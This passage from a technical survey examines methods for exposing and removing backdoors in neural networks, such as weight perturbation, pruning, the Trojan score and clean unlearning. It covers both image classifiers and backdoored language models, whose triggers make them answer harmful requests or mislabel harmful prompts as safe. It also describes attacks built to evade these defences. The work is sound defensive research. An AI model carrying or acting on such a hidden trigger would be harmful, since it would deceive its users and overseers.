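If the perturbation works through backdoor neurons, removing the neurons most sensitive to it should remove the backdoor. Wu and Wang gave every neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and trained the masks to keep the loss on clean samples low both with and without the worst perturbation they could find. They then pruned every neuron whose mask had fallen below 0.2. Using 500 clean images, they reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across six attacks from 97.59% to 1.15%, while clean accuracy (CA) fell by 1.47 points.

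Masks trained without perturbation, on clean samples alone, never came close to zero, and the ASR stayed high throughout. Pruning the neurons with the lowest masks still removed the backdoor once more than 5% were gone, but CA also began to drop sharply. This comparison is more informative than the averages because it shows that the perturbation helped to separate the backdoor's neurons from those the normal task needs.

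Other researchers have had mixed results with the defence. Li and colleagues ran it against ten attacks, after which the ASR averaged 9.61% and was 29.37% in the worst case. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a faint layer of random noise over the whole image. The ASR fell only from 100% to 97.24%, although Wu and Wang had reached 0.46% against an attack with almost the same settings. Sensitive neurons often carry the backdoor, but a particular run of the search may miss the right ones.

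### Waking the backdoor or destroying the normal task

Li and colleagues reused nearly the same search to expose backdoors, which they call adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). They start from random changes to the BatchNorm scales and shifts, make one pass through 500 clean samples to raise the loss, and then measure the model. Clean accuracy falls steeply while the attack success rate stays at 90% or above. AWP averaged 0.88 over ten attacks on their exposure score, where the ideal is about 1.

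This resembles Wu and Wang's result, but low CA with high ASR can have two different causes. The perturbation may activate the backdoor, so that its neurons fire on ordinary images. Or it may destroy the network's ability to do its normal task and leave the backdoor unchanged, inactive until someone supplies the trigger. Invented scores for a picture of a dog show the difference. The class with the highest score becomes the label, and the white square adds 10 to the airplane score.

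| Model | Picture | Dog | Frog | Airplane | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | plain | 8 | 2 | 1 | dog |
| Original | with square | 8 | 2 | 11 | airplane |
| Backdoor awake | plain | 8 | 2 | 10 | airplane |
| Normal task destroyed | plain | 2 | 3 | 1 | frog |
| Normal task destroyed | with square | 2 | 3 | 11 | airplane |

Both altered models misclassify the plain dog, and both would classify it as an airplane if it carried the square, so CA and ASR do not distinguish them. A defender without the trigger would still see a difference in how they classify clean samples. If the backdoor is active without the trigger, clean samples concentrate in class 0, which reveals the target label. If only the normal task is gone, the predicted classes depend on the damage and do not reveal the surviving backdoor. A trigger may still be easier to reconstruct from such a model because the normal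 features no longer interfere, but that requires a further search.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, an attack that spreads a backdoor over many neurons instead of a few prominent ones. Adding increasing noise to the BatchNorm parameters lowered the accuracy of both benign and Grond models, but Grond's attack success rate (ASR) stayed high, so the noise failed to remove the backdoor. It may have partly exposed the backdoor, which kept working as accuracy on the normal task fell, but only someone who already has the trigger can see that the ASR is high.

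Perturbing the weights is most likely to activate a backdoor when the backdoor's neurons sit just below their firing threshold and the payload is one fixed label. Sending everything to class 0 gives the wrong answer for nine images in ten, so a search for weight changes that raise the loss tends to activate the backdoor if a small change can do so. Random noise isn't directed towards raising the loss. It would activate the invented neuron only if it happened to hit a favourable combination of $\delta$ and $\xi$, and in a real network it would have to do so for enough neurons at once.

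A perturbation is more likely to damage the network without activating the backdoor when the backdoor's neurons are far below threshold, as with the bias of −0.90, or when they fire only if several patterns occur together. An attacker who controls training could presumably aim for this by making the neurons need a very strong input and designing a trigger that provides it. Damage without activation is also more likely at large budgets, where the search has many other ways to raise the loss. If the budget is large enough, the perturbation will damage the backdoor too.

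The pruning experiments suggest that the useful range can be narrow. Against the Blended backdoor with $\epsilon = 0.1$, pruning left an ASR of 65.19% after a one-step search and 0.90% after a ten-step search. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, it left 0.46% after one step and 31.34% after ten. Wu and Wang attribute this to a strong search within a large budget making too many neurons sensitive, so the backdoor's neurons no longer stand out. This is one attack on one type of network, but it is another reason to try several budgets and look at the class counts at each.

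Class counts can also miss a fully active backdoor. If the payload shifts every label by one, each of the ten classes still receives about a tenth of the images, and the model merely looks inaccurate. To detect this payload, the defender would have to tabulate true classes against predicted labels, which would make the pattern obvious.

### BAN: combining the noise with a feature mask

Xu and colleagues built the detector BAN on the same adversarial noise. They found that the noise activates backdoors, but the result varied a lot between searches on the same model, which they attributed to the random starting point. To make the results more consistent, they added a second step that separates the features used for the normal task from the rest.

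Write the network as $f_L(g(x))$, where $g$ computes the features that enter the last layer $f_L$. In their ResNet-18 there are 8,192 of these. The defender looks for a mask $m$, with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature, that minimises

$$L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big) \;-\; L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term trains the mask to keep features that are enough to predict the correct label $y$, the second trains it so that the leftover features give wrong answers, and the third keeps the mask small. The defender then runs clean samples through the network with the adversarial noise in its weights, passes on only the leftover features, $1-m$, and counts the predictions. If they concentrate in one class, BAN reports a backdoor. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used a budget of 0.3, 30 steps of noise search and clean samples equal to 1% of the training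 set. They lowered the budget to 0.1 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

The penalty $\lambda|m|$ fixes a weakness in an earlier detector, BTI-DBF, whose objective has only the first two terms. Without the penalty, the search can include nearly every feature in the mask. The correct labels are then easy to get, and the remaining part gives wrong answers because it is almost empty, whether or not the model has a backdoor. On a BadNets model, the mask summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192 without the penalty and 2,259 with it.

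Xu and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 models for each attack and 20 without an attack. The table shows how many each detector flagged. The Bpp attack uses a slight reduction in the number of colours as its trigger.

| Models (20 of each) | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets | 20 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended | 20 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
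| WaNet | 11 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Bpp | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse detects both attacks that add a fixed pattern to the image, but none of the input-aware or Bpp models. BTI-DBF does well on the input-aware and Bpp attacks, which change the features strongly, but badly on the older, simpler BadNets patch. Xu and colleagues argue that newer detectors rely on backdoor features being clearly distinct from normal ones, and that BadNets features are less distinct. Across three network types and 360 models, BAN was right 97.22% of the time, the improved BTI-DBF 86.39% and Neural Cleanse 60.56%.

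BAN flagged none of the 60 clean models, though with so few models the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 5%. The detector also looks sensitive to $\lambda$. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask summed to 7,898 at $\lambda = 0.7$ but only 597 at 0.8, and the detector uses 0.75. A defender can tune $\lambda$ by watching the size of the mask, without knowing whether the network has a backdoor, but would probably have to retune it for a different kind of network.

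In a test on a small network of four plain layers, the BadNets version put 3,607 of 5,000 clean images into the target class after the noise and mask were applied. The benign version put 419 there, slightly fewer than the 500 expected by chance. This count covers only the target class, so it does not rule out a drift towards another class, as Wu and Wang saw.

There is also indirect evidence that the noise activates the backdoor. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean samples, both in the ordinary way and with a second loss term that penalises wrong labels while the adversarial noise is in the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning left a BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 87.81% and a Blended one with 99.99%. With the noise term, the figures were 1.97% and 4.10%. They suggest that ordinary training does little to remove the backdoor because clean images don't normally activate it, and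 that training can correct it once the noise activates it on those images.

Xu and colleagues propose detecting backdoors whose payload shifts every label by examining the predictions for each class separately. Their experiments with such backdoors measure removal, not detection, so it is not yet known how well the proposal works.

### Noise on the activations

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, leave the weights alone and add random noise to every neuron's output while the network runs. Let $s$ be the network's scores for the classes and $\sigma$ now the size of the noise. They prove that

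$$s(x;\sigma) = \sigma\, U v + e(x;\sigma)$$

where $U$ stands for the weights of the last layer, $v$ depends on the noise and the network but not on the image $x$, and the remainder $e$ stays within a fixed bound however large $\sigma$ gets. So as the noise grows, the image matters less and less. Suppose that the image favours dog over airplane by 8 points and that one draw of noise favours airplane by $1.5\sigma$. At $\sigma = 2$ dog still leads by 5, and at $\sigma = 10$ airplane leads by 7, as it would for any other picture with a lead of that size or less.

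Repeating this with fresh noise gives a distribution over classes that depends only on the model. The theorem applies to both clean and backdoored networks and does not predict which class will be most common. In experiments, backdoored models concentrate their predictions on their target class, while benign models spread theirs more widely. Ren and colleagues add that noise on the inputs or the weights does not readily show this difference. This need not conflict with Wu and Wang's results, because they used gradients to choose their weight changes instead of drawing them at random.

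### Scaling the weights to test a single input

Perturbing an image can also help to decide whether it contains a trigger. STRIP does this by blending the image with others. A later detector, SCALE-UP, multiplies all the image's pixel values by increasing amounts and checks whether the label stays the same, as it tends to do more often for triggered images. But pixel values stop at 255, so brightening the image may turn the background white and hide a trigger that is a white square. A clean image made of pure black and white doesn't change at all, so its label stays the same and it can be mistaken for a triggered image.

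Weights have no such upper limit. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the BatchNorm scales and shifts by 1.5, starting with the last layer and working backwards, to produce a series of models with more and more layers amplified. For each image, it averages the amplified models' confidence in the label that the original model gives, and it treats the image as triggered if that average is above a threshold.

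In an invented example, the detector uses five amplified models and a threshold of 0.9. An image of a dog with the white square gets the label airplane, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97. The average is 0.98, so the detector rejects the image. An image of a dog without the square gets the label dog, with confidences of 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.46, so the detector accepts the image.

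Hou and colleagues saw this pattern with BadNets, WaNet and a third attack on CIFAR-10. As they amplified more layers, confidence on triggered images barely changed, while confidence on clean images fell. In a benign model, confidence fell at almost the same rate on both kinds of image, so the trigger pattern does not resist amplification on its own.

According to their theorem, if the features at some layer follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, amplifying that layer's BatchNorm parameters can make the features arbitrarily large, and beyond a certain size the backdoored network assigns the target label to any image. This conclusion is strong because it covers all sufficiently large features, not only those that resemble the trigger's. In practice, amplifying a single layer sometimes needed an unreasonably large factor and gave unstable results, so the detector amplifies several layers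 by a modest factor.

If real networks behave as the theorem describes, a defender could find the target label by running the clean samples through the amplified models and seeing which class they collect in. But a genuine picture from the target class, such as an airplane, would also keep its label under amplification, so the detector would tend to raise its false alarms on clean images of that class.

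## Pruning the network until little is left

Pruning sets weights or whole neurons to zero, which is a harsher change than perturbing or scaling them. Two papers lead to opposite predictions about whether a backdoor or the network's accuracy on clean inputs fails first under pruning. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) expected the backdoor to fail first, because its neurons are idle on clean inputs and their method removed idle neurons first. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found heavily pruned networks that still responded to the trigger but classified ordinary images no better than chance. They call such a network a "winning Trojan ticket".

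Pruning exposes a backdoor that still works after the network can no longer do its normal task. If the backdoor fails first, pruning removes it while the network still appears to work normally, and a defender without the trigger never learns that it was there. Both groups got the result they expected, and much of the difference between their results comes from the order in which they removed parts of the network.

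### Removing idle neurons first

Liu and colleagues tested three backdoored networks: a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign classifier triggered by a Post-it note. All three were convolutional networks, whose layers slide small blocks of weights, called filters, across the input, so pruning a neuron means removing a whole filter. They pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network, starting with the neurons that were least active on clean inputs.

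The pruning first removed neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, which disabled the backdoor while clean accuracy (CA) stayed high. Finally, it removed neurons that served the normal task, and CA fell. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. When Liu and colleagues stopped pruning after CA had fallen by about 4%, ASR had dropped from 99% to 0% for the faces, from 77% to 13% for the digits and from 98% to 35% for the traffic signs.

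The digit backdoor adds one to whatever digit the speaker says, so it depends on digit recognition. Liu and colleagues removed most of the backdoor and left digit recognition almost intact, which shows that digit recognition does not depend on the backdoor.

Attackers can defeat this pruning order. Liu and colleagues themselves designed a "pruning-aware" attack that makes clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports an attack whose success rate fell considerably less than clean accuracy at every level of idle-neuron pruning. An experimenter who has the trigger would count that as exposing the backdoor, because it outlasted the normal task. A defender without the trigger would have less evidence, because the Marksman attacker can generate a different trigger for each class, so predictions have no single target label to collect in.

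### How the criterion decides which task survives

The most common way to prune a network is by magnitude, which removes the smallest weights because they have the least effect on the output. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed one filter at a time from backdoored ResNet-18 models and measured how much the loss rose on clean images and, separately, on triggered ones. Across six attacks, most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that were equally important for the normal task.

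They explain this by weight decay, a standard part of training that constantly shrinks every weight. Only weights that help to lower the training loss stay large, and in a poisoned training set a weight can help with either task. Let $\theta_c$ be the part of a filter that serves the normal task, $\theta$ the whole filter, and $C$ an increasing function that relates a filter's size to its importance. The filter's importance for the normal task is then

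$$C(\|\theta_c\|) \le C(\|\theta\|)$$

If the clean part has size 2 and the backdoor part size 4, the whole filter has size $\sqrt{2^2+4^2}$, or about 4.5, but it contributes no more to the normal task than a clean filter of size 2.

A neuron can therefore be idle on clean images and have large weights. The following invented network of four neurons shows what happens then.

| Neuron | Role | Size of weights | Activation on clean images |
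|---|---|---|---|
| A | responds to the white square | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| B | responds to wings | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| C | responds to wheels | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| D | none | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Pruning by activation removes the neurons in the order D, A, C, B. After two steps the network has lost its backdoor but can still distinguish airplanes from trucks. Pruning by magnitude removes them in the order D, C, B, A, so after three steps only A, the backdoor neuron, is left. The two predictions are compatible because they describe different orders of removal.

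The pattern has exceptions. Li, Jiang and Yi found that the more advanced attacks DFST and LIRA may leave backdoor filters with weights so small that the filters are hard to distinguish from redundant ones. Magnitude pruning would presumably remove these filters early. They also found filters whose removal raised both losses, which agrees with the overlap that Lin and colleagues measured. Their own defence reverses the usual criterion by removing large filters that the network can lose without much harm to clean accuracy, and this was enough to defend against BadNets and WaNet.

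Random pruning removes weights without regard to size or activation. Suppose a backdoor needs three particular weights and the defender removes half of all weights at random. All three survive with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. If the network has ten separate sets of three weights, any one of which is enough for the backdoor to work, at least one set survives with probability $1-0.875^{10}$, or about 74%. At 90% sparsity, that probability falls to about 1%. A backdoor that needs few weights is therefore unlikely to survive random pruning at extreme sparsity unless it has very many copies.

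### Iterative magnitude pruning and the ticket

The name "ticket" comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a large network contains a sparse part that could have reached about the same accuracy if someone had trained it alone. Researchers search for such parts by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the network.
2. Set the smallest of the remaining weights to zero.
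3. Train what is left, usually after returning its weights to values from early in training, and go back to step 2.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, 10.7% are left after ten rounds and 1.2% after twenty.

Chen and colleagues applied this procedure to networks with backdoors and tracked both rates. Their experiments covered four network types and three image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As sparsity rose, CA dropped much faster than ASR. With more pruning, both reached a low level. Chen and colleagues report that ASR then surged again at one particular sparsity while CA stayed low.

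As with weight perturbation, a high attack success rate and chance-level clean accuracy do not show whether the backdoor still needs its trigger, because a collapsed network that labels every image "airplane" gives the same results. Counting how many clean images the network assigns to each class would distinguish these cases, but the defender would then need to know how often a network without a backdoor collapses into a single class at the same sparsity.

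The retraining also changes what it means for a backdoor to survive pruning. Each round uses the poisoned data, which includes triggered images, so the network can relearn a backdoor that pruning has weakened. The ticket may show how few weights are enough to learn the rule "white square means airplane", which is much simpler than the rules for telling dogs from cats. The survival premise instead requires a backdoor to survive damage without any new training, which is what Liu and colleagues tested.

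### The Trojan score

A defender can't look for the surge in ASR, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore use a substitute that they call the Trojan score. At each sparsity, they take the pruned network $\phi$ and fine-tune a copy of it for ten steps, which gives $\phi_{10}$. They then mix the weights of the two networks in varying proportions. At a mixing share of 0.3, for example, every weight is 30% of its value in $\phi$ plus 70% of its value in $\phi_{10}$. As the share $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along a straight line from one network to the other. With $E$ for the error rate, the score is

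$$S = \max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} E\big(\alpha\phi + (1-\alpha)\phi_{10}\big) - \frac{E(\phi)+E(\phi_{10})}{2}$$

The first term is the highest error on the path, and the second is the mean of the errors at its two ends. If the error at some point on the path is higher than at both ends, there is a barrier between the networks, which suggests that even ten steps moved the ticket into a different region of weight space. Chen and colleagues treat this as a measure of the ticket's stability and use it to locate the winning Trojan ticket.

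Three invented tickets show how the score behaves.

| Ticket | Error before fine-tuning | Error after ten steps | Highest error on the path | Trojan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 60% | 90% | 90 − 74 = 16 points |
| 2 | 88% | 60% | 88% | 88 − 74 = 14 points |
| 3 | 70% | 66% | 80% | 80 − 68 = 12 points |

On ticket 2 the error falls steadily from 88% to 60%, so there is no barrier at all, yet it scores 14 points. This always happens when the two ends differ. The path includes its own ends, so its highest error is at least as large as the worse of the two, and

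$$S \;\ge\; \max\{E(\phi),E(\phi_{10})\} - \frac{E(\phi)+E(\phi_{10})}{2} \;=\; \frac{|E(\phi)-E(\phi_{10})|}{2}$$

The score equals half the gap between the end errors plus the height of any barrier above the worse end. Ticket 1 has a half-gap of 14 points and a barrier of 2, while ticket 3 has a half-gap of 2 and a barrier of 10. Ticket 1 therefore scores higher, 16 against 12, even though its barrier is a fifth as high. A high Trojan score can therefore mean only that the pruned network performed badly and ten steps of training improved it a lot.

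Clean networks have this property too. Pruning a clean network far enough raises its error, and a little training usually reverses some of the increase, so its score will be above zero at some sparsities and highest at one of them. For any network, the defender can use the peak to choose which pruned version to examine, but has to judge from what they find in that version whether the network has a backdoor.

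### Recovering the trigger from the ticket

Chen and colleagues search the ticket for a trigger, much as Neural Cleanse searches a complete network. The ticket should be easier to search because little of the normal task remains to interfere. They report that the procedure worked across their datasets and network types.

A recovered trigger is much stronger evidence if it works on the original network as well as the ticket, because the original network classifies clean images correctly. If a ticket already labels most pictures "airplane", almost any pattern will appear to work on it, including an empty one. According to their documentation, Chen and colleagues' published recovery script takes a single model file, which weakly suggests that they tested the triggers on the ticket. A defender has the original network and can test a trigger on it in a few seconds.

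Even a pattern that works on the original network does not prove that the network has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse once returned a working "trigger" for an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 class, and a search of the ticket could also produce a false trigger. A defender would need to know how often the search returns equally convincing patterns from clean networks before rejecting a network on this evidence alone.

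Unlike most of the defences so far, the method needs no clean samples. It does need the training set, including the poisoned images, because every round of pruning involves training. It therefore suits someone who has trained a network on data from the open web and now distrusts that data. Someone who has only a downloaded model and 500 clean images cannot follow the procedure as Chen and colleagues describe it.

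### Pruning backdoored language models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on language models in *ToxScreen*. They trained about 800 backdoored models from six open models ranging from 1 to 70 billion weights. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year and a style of slang. Each of the four kinds of backdoor causes a different behaviour: the model answers harmful requests it would normally refuse, answers ordinary questions in a very negative tone, labels harmful prompts "safe", or writes negatively about one named person.

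They assume the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted reference model. In their main test, the defender gets a list of about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) with the trigger included, and ranks them by how often each sets off the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. Since the list always contained the trigger, this result is better evidence of how far a trigger stands out than of how easily a defender would come across it. In some models the trigger hardly stood out. For a safety classifier built on the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label.

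In their pruning experiment, they expected pruning to destroy the network's backdoor before its general abilities, a hypothesis similar to that of Liu and colleagues. They reasoned that the network would store general abilities redundantly in many places because it learned them through long training on varied text, while a backdoor learned through brief fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples would occupy a small, local part of the network.

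Hughes and colleagues applied five pruning strategies at sparsities of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%. Two are structured, meaning they remove whole components. One removes attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the other removes MLP layers, which process each token separately. The remaining three remove individual weights by magnitude across the whole model, by magnitude within each layer, or at random. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 0.25. The table adds two calculations to their figures: the share of the original ASR that remained after pruning, and the share of the original above-guessing MMLU score that remained.

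| Backdoor | Pruning | ASR | MMLU after | ASR left | MMLU above guessing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | half of the attention heads | 21% → 10% | 0.43–0.45 | 48% | 55–61% |
| Refusal | half of the MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 0.43–0.45 | 33% | 55–61% |
| Refusal | half of the weights, whole model | 21% → 2% | 0.30 | 10% | 15% |
| Sentiment | structured, 50% | 46% → 26% | 0.44 | 57% | 58% |
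| Sentiment | 90% sparsity | 46% → 61–81% | 0.24 | 133–176% | none |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for refusal under structured pruning, where the backdoor degraded faster than MMLU, but fails for sentiment. When MMLU is measured as the score above chance, the difference for refusal is clear only when MLP layers are pruned. When attention heads are pruned, the backdoor and general ability decline almost together. The difference looks larger on raw scores because the models kept about 75% of their MMLU result.

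The starting ASR for refusal, 21%, is also low. Even the strongest refusal backdoors that Hughes and colleagues trained had success rates with the trigger of only 22% to 82%, depending on the model, and one of these models already complied with 45% of harmful prompts without the trigger. Part of the 21% may therefore be compliance unrelated to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues don't give the rate without the trigger for the pruned models, so the fall to 10% or 7% could reflect a weaker backdoor, fewer harmful answers in general, or both.

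### How small and local is a backdoor?

The sentiment result is the more striking one for exposing hidden behaviour. At 90% sparsity the models had lost all measurable general knowledge, yet the negative tone appeared more often than before. This looks like the language-model counterpart of the winning Trojan ticket. It could also be a measurement error, because another language model judged the tone and may have classed a ruined network's garbled output as dramatically negative. Two comparisons would separate these explanations: the same pruned models without the trigger, and equally pruned clean models. Hughes and colleagues trained a matched clean model for every configuration, so the second comparison would need little new work.

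Whichever explanation is right, the result weakens the idea that narrow fine-tuning always produces a small, local backdoor that pruning can remove. At 50% sparsity, the sentiment backdoor declined at the same rate as general ability, as one would expect if the network stored both equally widely.

The early decline of the refusal backdoor is not good evidence of a local circuit either, because its payload is harder to produce. A refusal backdoor has to give a usable answer to a harmful question, which a model that has lost half its layers may be unable to write, while a sentiment backdoor needs only a few gloomy phrases. The refusal backdoor would fail earlier even if the part that recognises the trigger were equally large and robust in both cases. The pruning results alone therefore can't locate the backdoor.

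There may also be no single answer, since a backdoor has several parts. Recognizing "pls" could depend on very few weights, while changing the tone could draw on all of the model's language ability. Damage to the weights that recognize "pls" would stop the backdoor from triggering, but damage to those that change the tone would only make its output cruder.

### What else pruning damages

Comparing ASR with MMLU raises a further problem, because the model has to write an answer for ASR but only has to choose an option for MMLU. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found that pruning harms these abilities unequally. They removed half the weights of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model with Wanda, a method that ranks each weight by its size times the strength of the signal it receives. Among questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned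 model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer unaided for 39% in Swahili and 12% in English. As a fraction of how far each score could have fallen, the average loss was 0.21 for written answers and 0.05 for multiple choice.

A backdoor that needs written output can appear to decline faster than general ability even if pruning damages both equally. A fairer test of the ToxScreen hypothesis would compare the pruned models' written answers to harmless questions with their harmful answers.

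When a pruned model could recognise an answer but not produce it, the first token of that answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's candidates for the next token. Models commonly give their top candidate, so a small change in ranking is enough to hide an answer. Wen and colleagues drew ten random samples for each question the pruned model had got wrong, and the right answer appeared among them 31.4% of the time, compared with 19.5% for questions the original model had got wrong. A defender who prunes a language model should also draw several samples per prompt, since a planted behaviour could likewise rank just below the top and never appear in the model's most likely reply.

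Magnitude pruning in particular can ruin a language model at sparsities that image classifiers tolerate. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that removing half the weights this way reduced an untampered Qwen model's scores to 0% on several standard tests. A defender learns hardly anything from the output of a model this damaged. Lower sparsities are more useful, but they can produce behaviour that looks planted when it isn't.

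Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no known backdoor. They tested it on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The intact model ranked the right name above the wrong one 94.8% of the time. After they pruned the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest weights, this fell to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which means the model systematically ranked the wrong name higher. Removing half of the attention heads by magnitude caused a different kind of failure, with accuracy of 45.7%, close to guessing.

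The model with pruned neurons still had all 26 attention heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for this task, but the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output were attending to the other name instead. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that pruning had removed the largest MLP neurons, which these heads rely on, but their procedure removed the smallest. The reason for the reversal is therefore unclear, and the result comes from one model. The reversal faded with heavier pruning, and accuracy was back up to 42.2% with 70% of the neurons gone.

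If an unfamiliar model consistently preferred wrong answers after light pruning, this would look much like a hidden behaviour that the pruning had revealed. Only pruning a comparable clean model in the same way could show that the preference is a side effect. A defender could also wrongly assume that behaviour seen after an edit was active before it. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only after someone prunes it.

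## Fine-tuning the model to forget its normal task

Pruning and noise change the weights directly. A defender can also damage a network by training it on a few hundred clean samples with the usual goal reversed, so that it gets worse at its normal task. The more obvious approach, fine-tuning the network on clean samples with their correct labels, often leaves much of a backdoor intact.

### Why correct labels may not reach the backdoor

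Take a neuron that responds to the white square. Its output is $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x + b)$, and it passes that output to the next layer through a weight $v$. If $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the sum that $v$ feeds into, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = g\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} g\,v\,x & \text{if } h > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } h = 0\end{cases}$$

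When a picture doesn't contain the square, $h$ is zero, so both gradients are zero and training changes neither the weights that detect the square nor the weight that passes the signal on. After a thousand such pictures, the neuron still fires on the square as before, although weight decay may shrink its weights a little.

The other neurons' weights don't change much either, because the network already classifies most clean samples correctly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of class $j$ is $p_j - y_j$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 on a picture of a dog, the gradient on the dog score is only −0.01.

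Li and colleagues also say that inactive neurons make backdoors resistant to fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models on 500 clean images, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98.94% to 38.29%. The final ASR varied widely, from 9.90% for WaNet to 100% for a clean-label attack called Adv, which fine-tuning did not reduce. Inactivity can't fully explain the resistance, since the same procedure largely removed some backdoors.

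The size of the training steps probably explains part of the difference. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) recommend a large learning rate (the factor that sets the step size) when fine-tuning on correct labels to weaken a backdoor. Accuracy then drops to roughly zero in the first pass or two through the data and recovers afterwards, to about 80% with 2,000 clean images and about 60% with 1,000. A defender who wants to see the backdoor can stop after the drop, before accuracy recovers, provided that the backdoor is still there.

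### Clean unlearning, step by step

Clean unlearning runs ordinary training backwards. It first appeared in Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), a removal method that several of the same researchers published in 2023. Li and colleagues turned it into a general step for exposing backdoors, which a defender can carry out before detection as well as removal. On CIFAR-10 it goes like this:

1. Copy the suspect model and take 500 clean images with their correct labels.
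2. Compute the loss $L$ on a batch of 128 images.
3. Move the weights in the direction that raises the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$, with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01.
4. Repeat until clean accuracy (CA) falls below 10% or the loss exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, which they set to 40.

The threshold is needed because the loss has no upper limit. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and it grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3. A loss of 40 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so $\gamma$ is a guard against numerical collapse and the accuracy test should normally end the process first. (The printed objective maximises $|L - \gamma|$, which taken literally would lower a loss that starts below $\gamma$. The description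 and the settings make the intention clear.)

Accuracy falls quickly. In one example from *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024), test accuracy was down to 27.98% after one pass through the clean samples and 4.18% after two. A network that had merely forgotten its task should guess, and so score about 10%. This network scored well below that, so it has learned to avoid the correct answer, and it must still be using some of what it learned about the image classes.

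The backdoor may survive because its neurons are inactive, just as they are during training on correct labels. A neuron with zero output has a zero gradient whether the defender is lowering the loss or raising it. But this predicts only that the backdoor stays inactive. It doesn't explain why images without a trigger end up in the target class, as Li and colleagues observed in models with three different backdoors.

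Min and colleagues offer a second answer, that strengthening the backdoor raises the loss. This is also why adversarial noise can activate a backdoor. More precisely, the gradient formula implies that clean unlearning raises the score of each wrong class in proportion to the probability that class already has. Suppose the network gives a picture of a dog the probabilities below. The last two columns show the direction in which one step pushes each score under clean unlearning and under training on random labels (discussed next), respectively.

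| Class | Probability | Push from clean unlearning | Average push from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (correct) | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| Airplane | 0.06 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Frog | 0.03 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.0014 | +0.0014 | +0.099 |

Airplane has a small lead over the other wrong classes, so clean unlearning pushes it up most, which widens its lead and makes the next push larger. If poisoning has given class 0 a similar lead on many pictures, the errors should concentrate in that class. The push reaches neurons that are at least slightly active, and as these grow they may bring others above their threshold. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that clean unlearning raised neuron activations on triggered images.

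Even in a clean network, some wrong class will start out more likely than the others, so one dominant class is weak evidence of a backdoor here, as it was after weight perturbation.

### Training on wrong labels

Confusion fine-tuning reaches a similar state by ordinary training on false labels. Li and colleagues give each clean image a random label from the ten classes and fine-tune for fewer than 20 passes. The year before, Xie and colleagues had used a simpler form of wrong labelling to extract a backdoor. They shifted every label by one, so that dogs were labelled as frogs and ships as trucks, and made a single pass through 2,000 images. They also tried random wrong labels and labels spread evenly over all the wrong classes, with much the same result.

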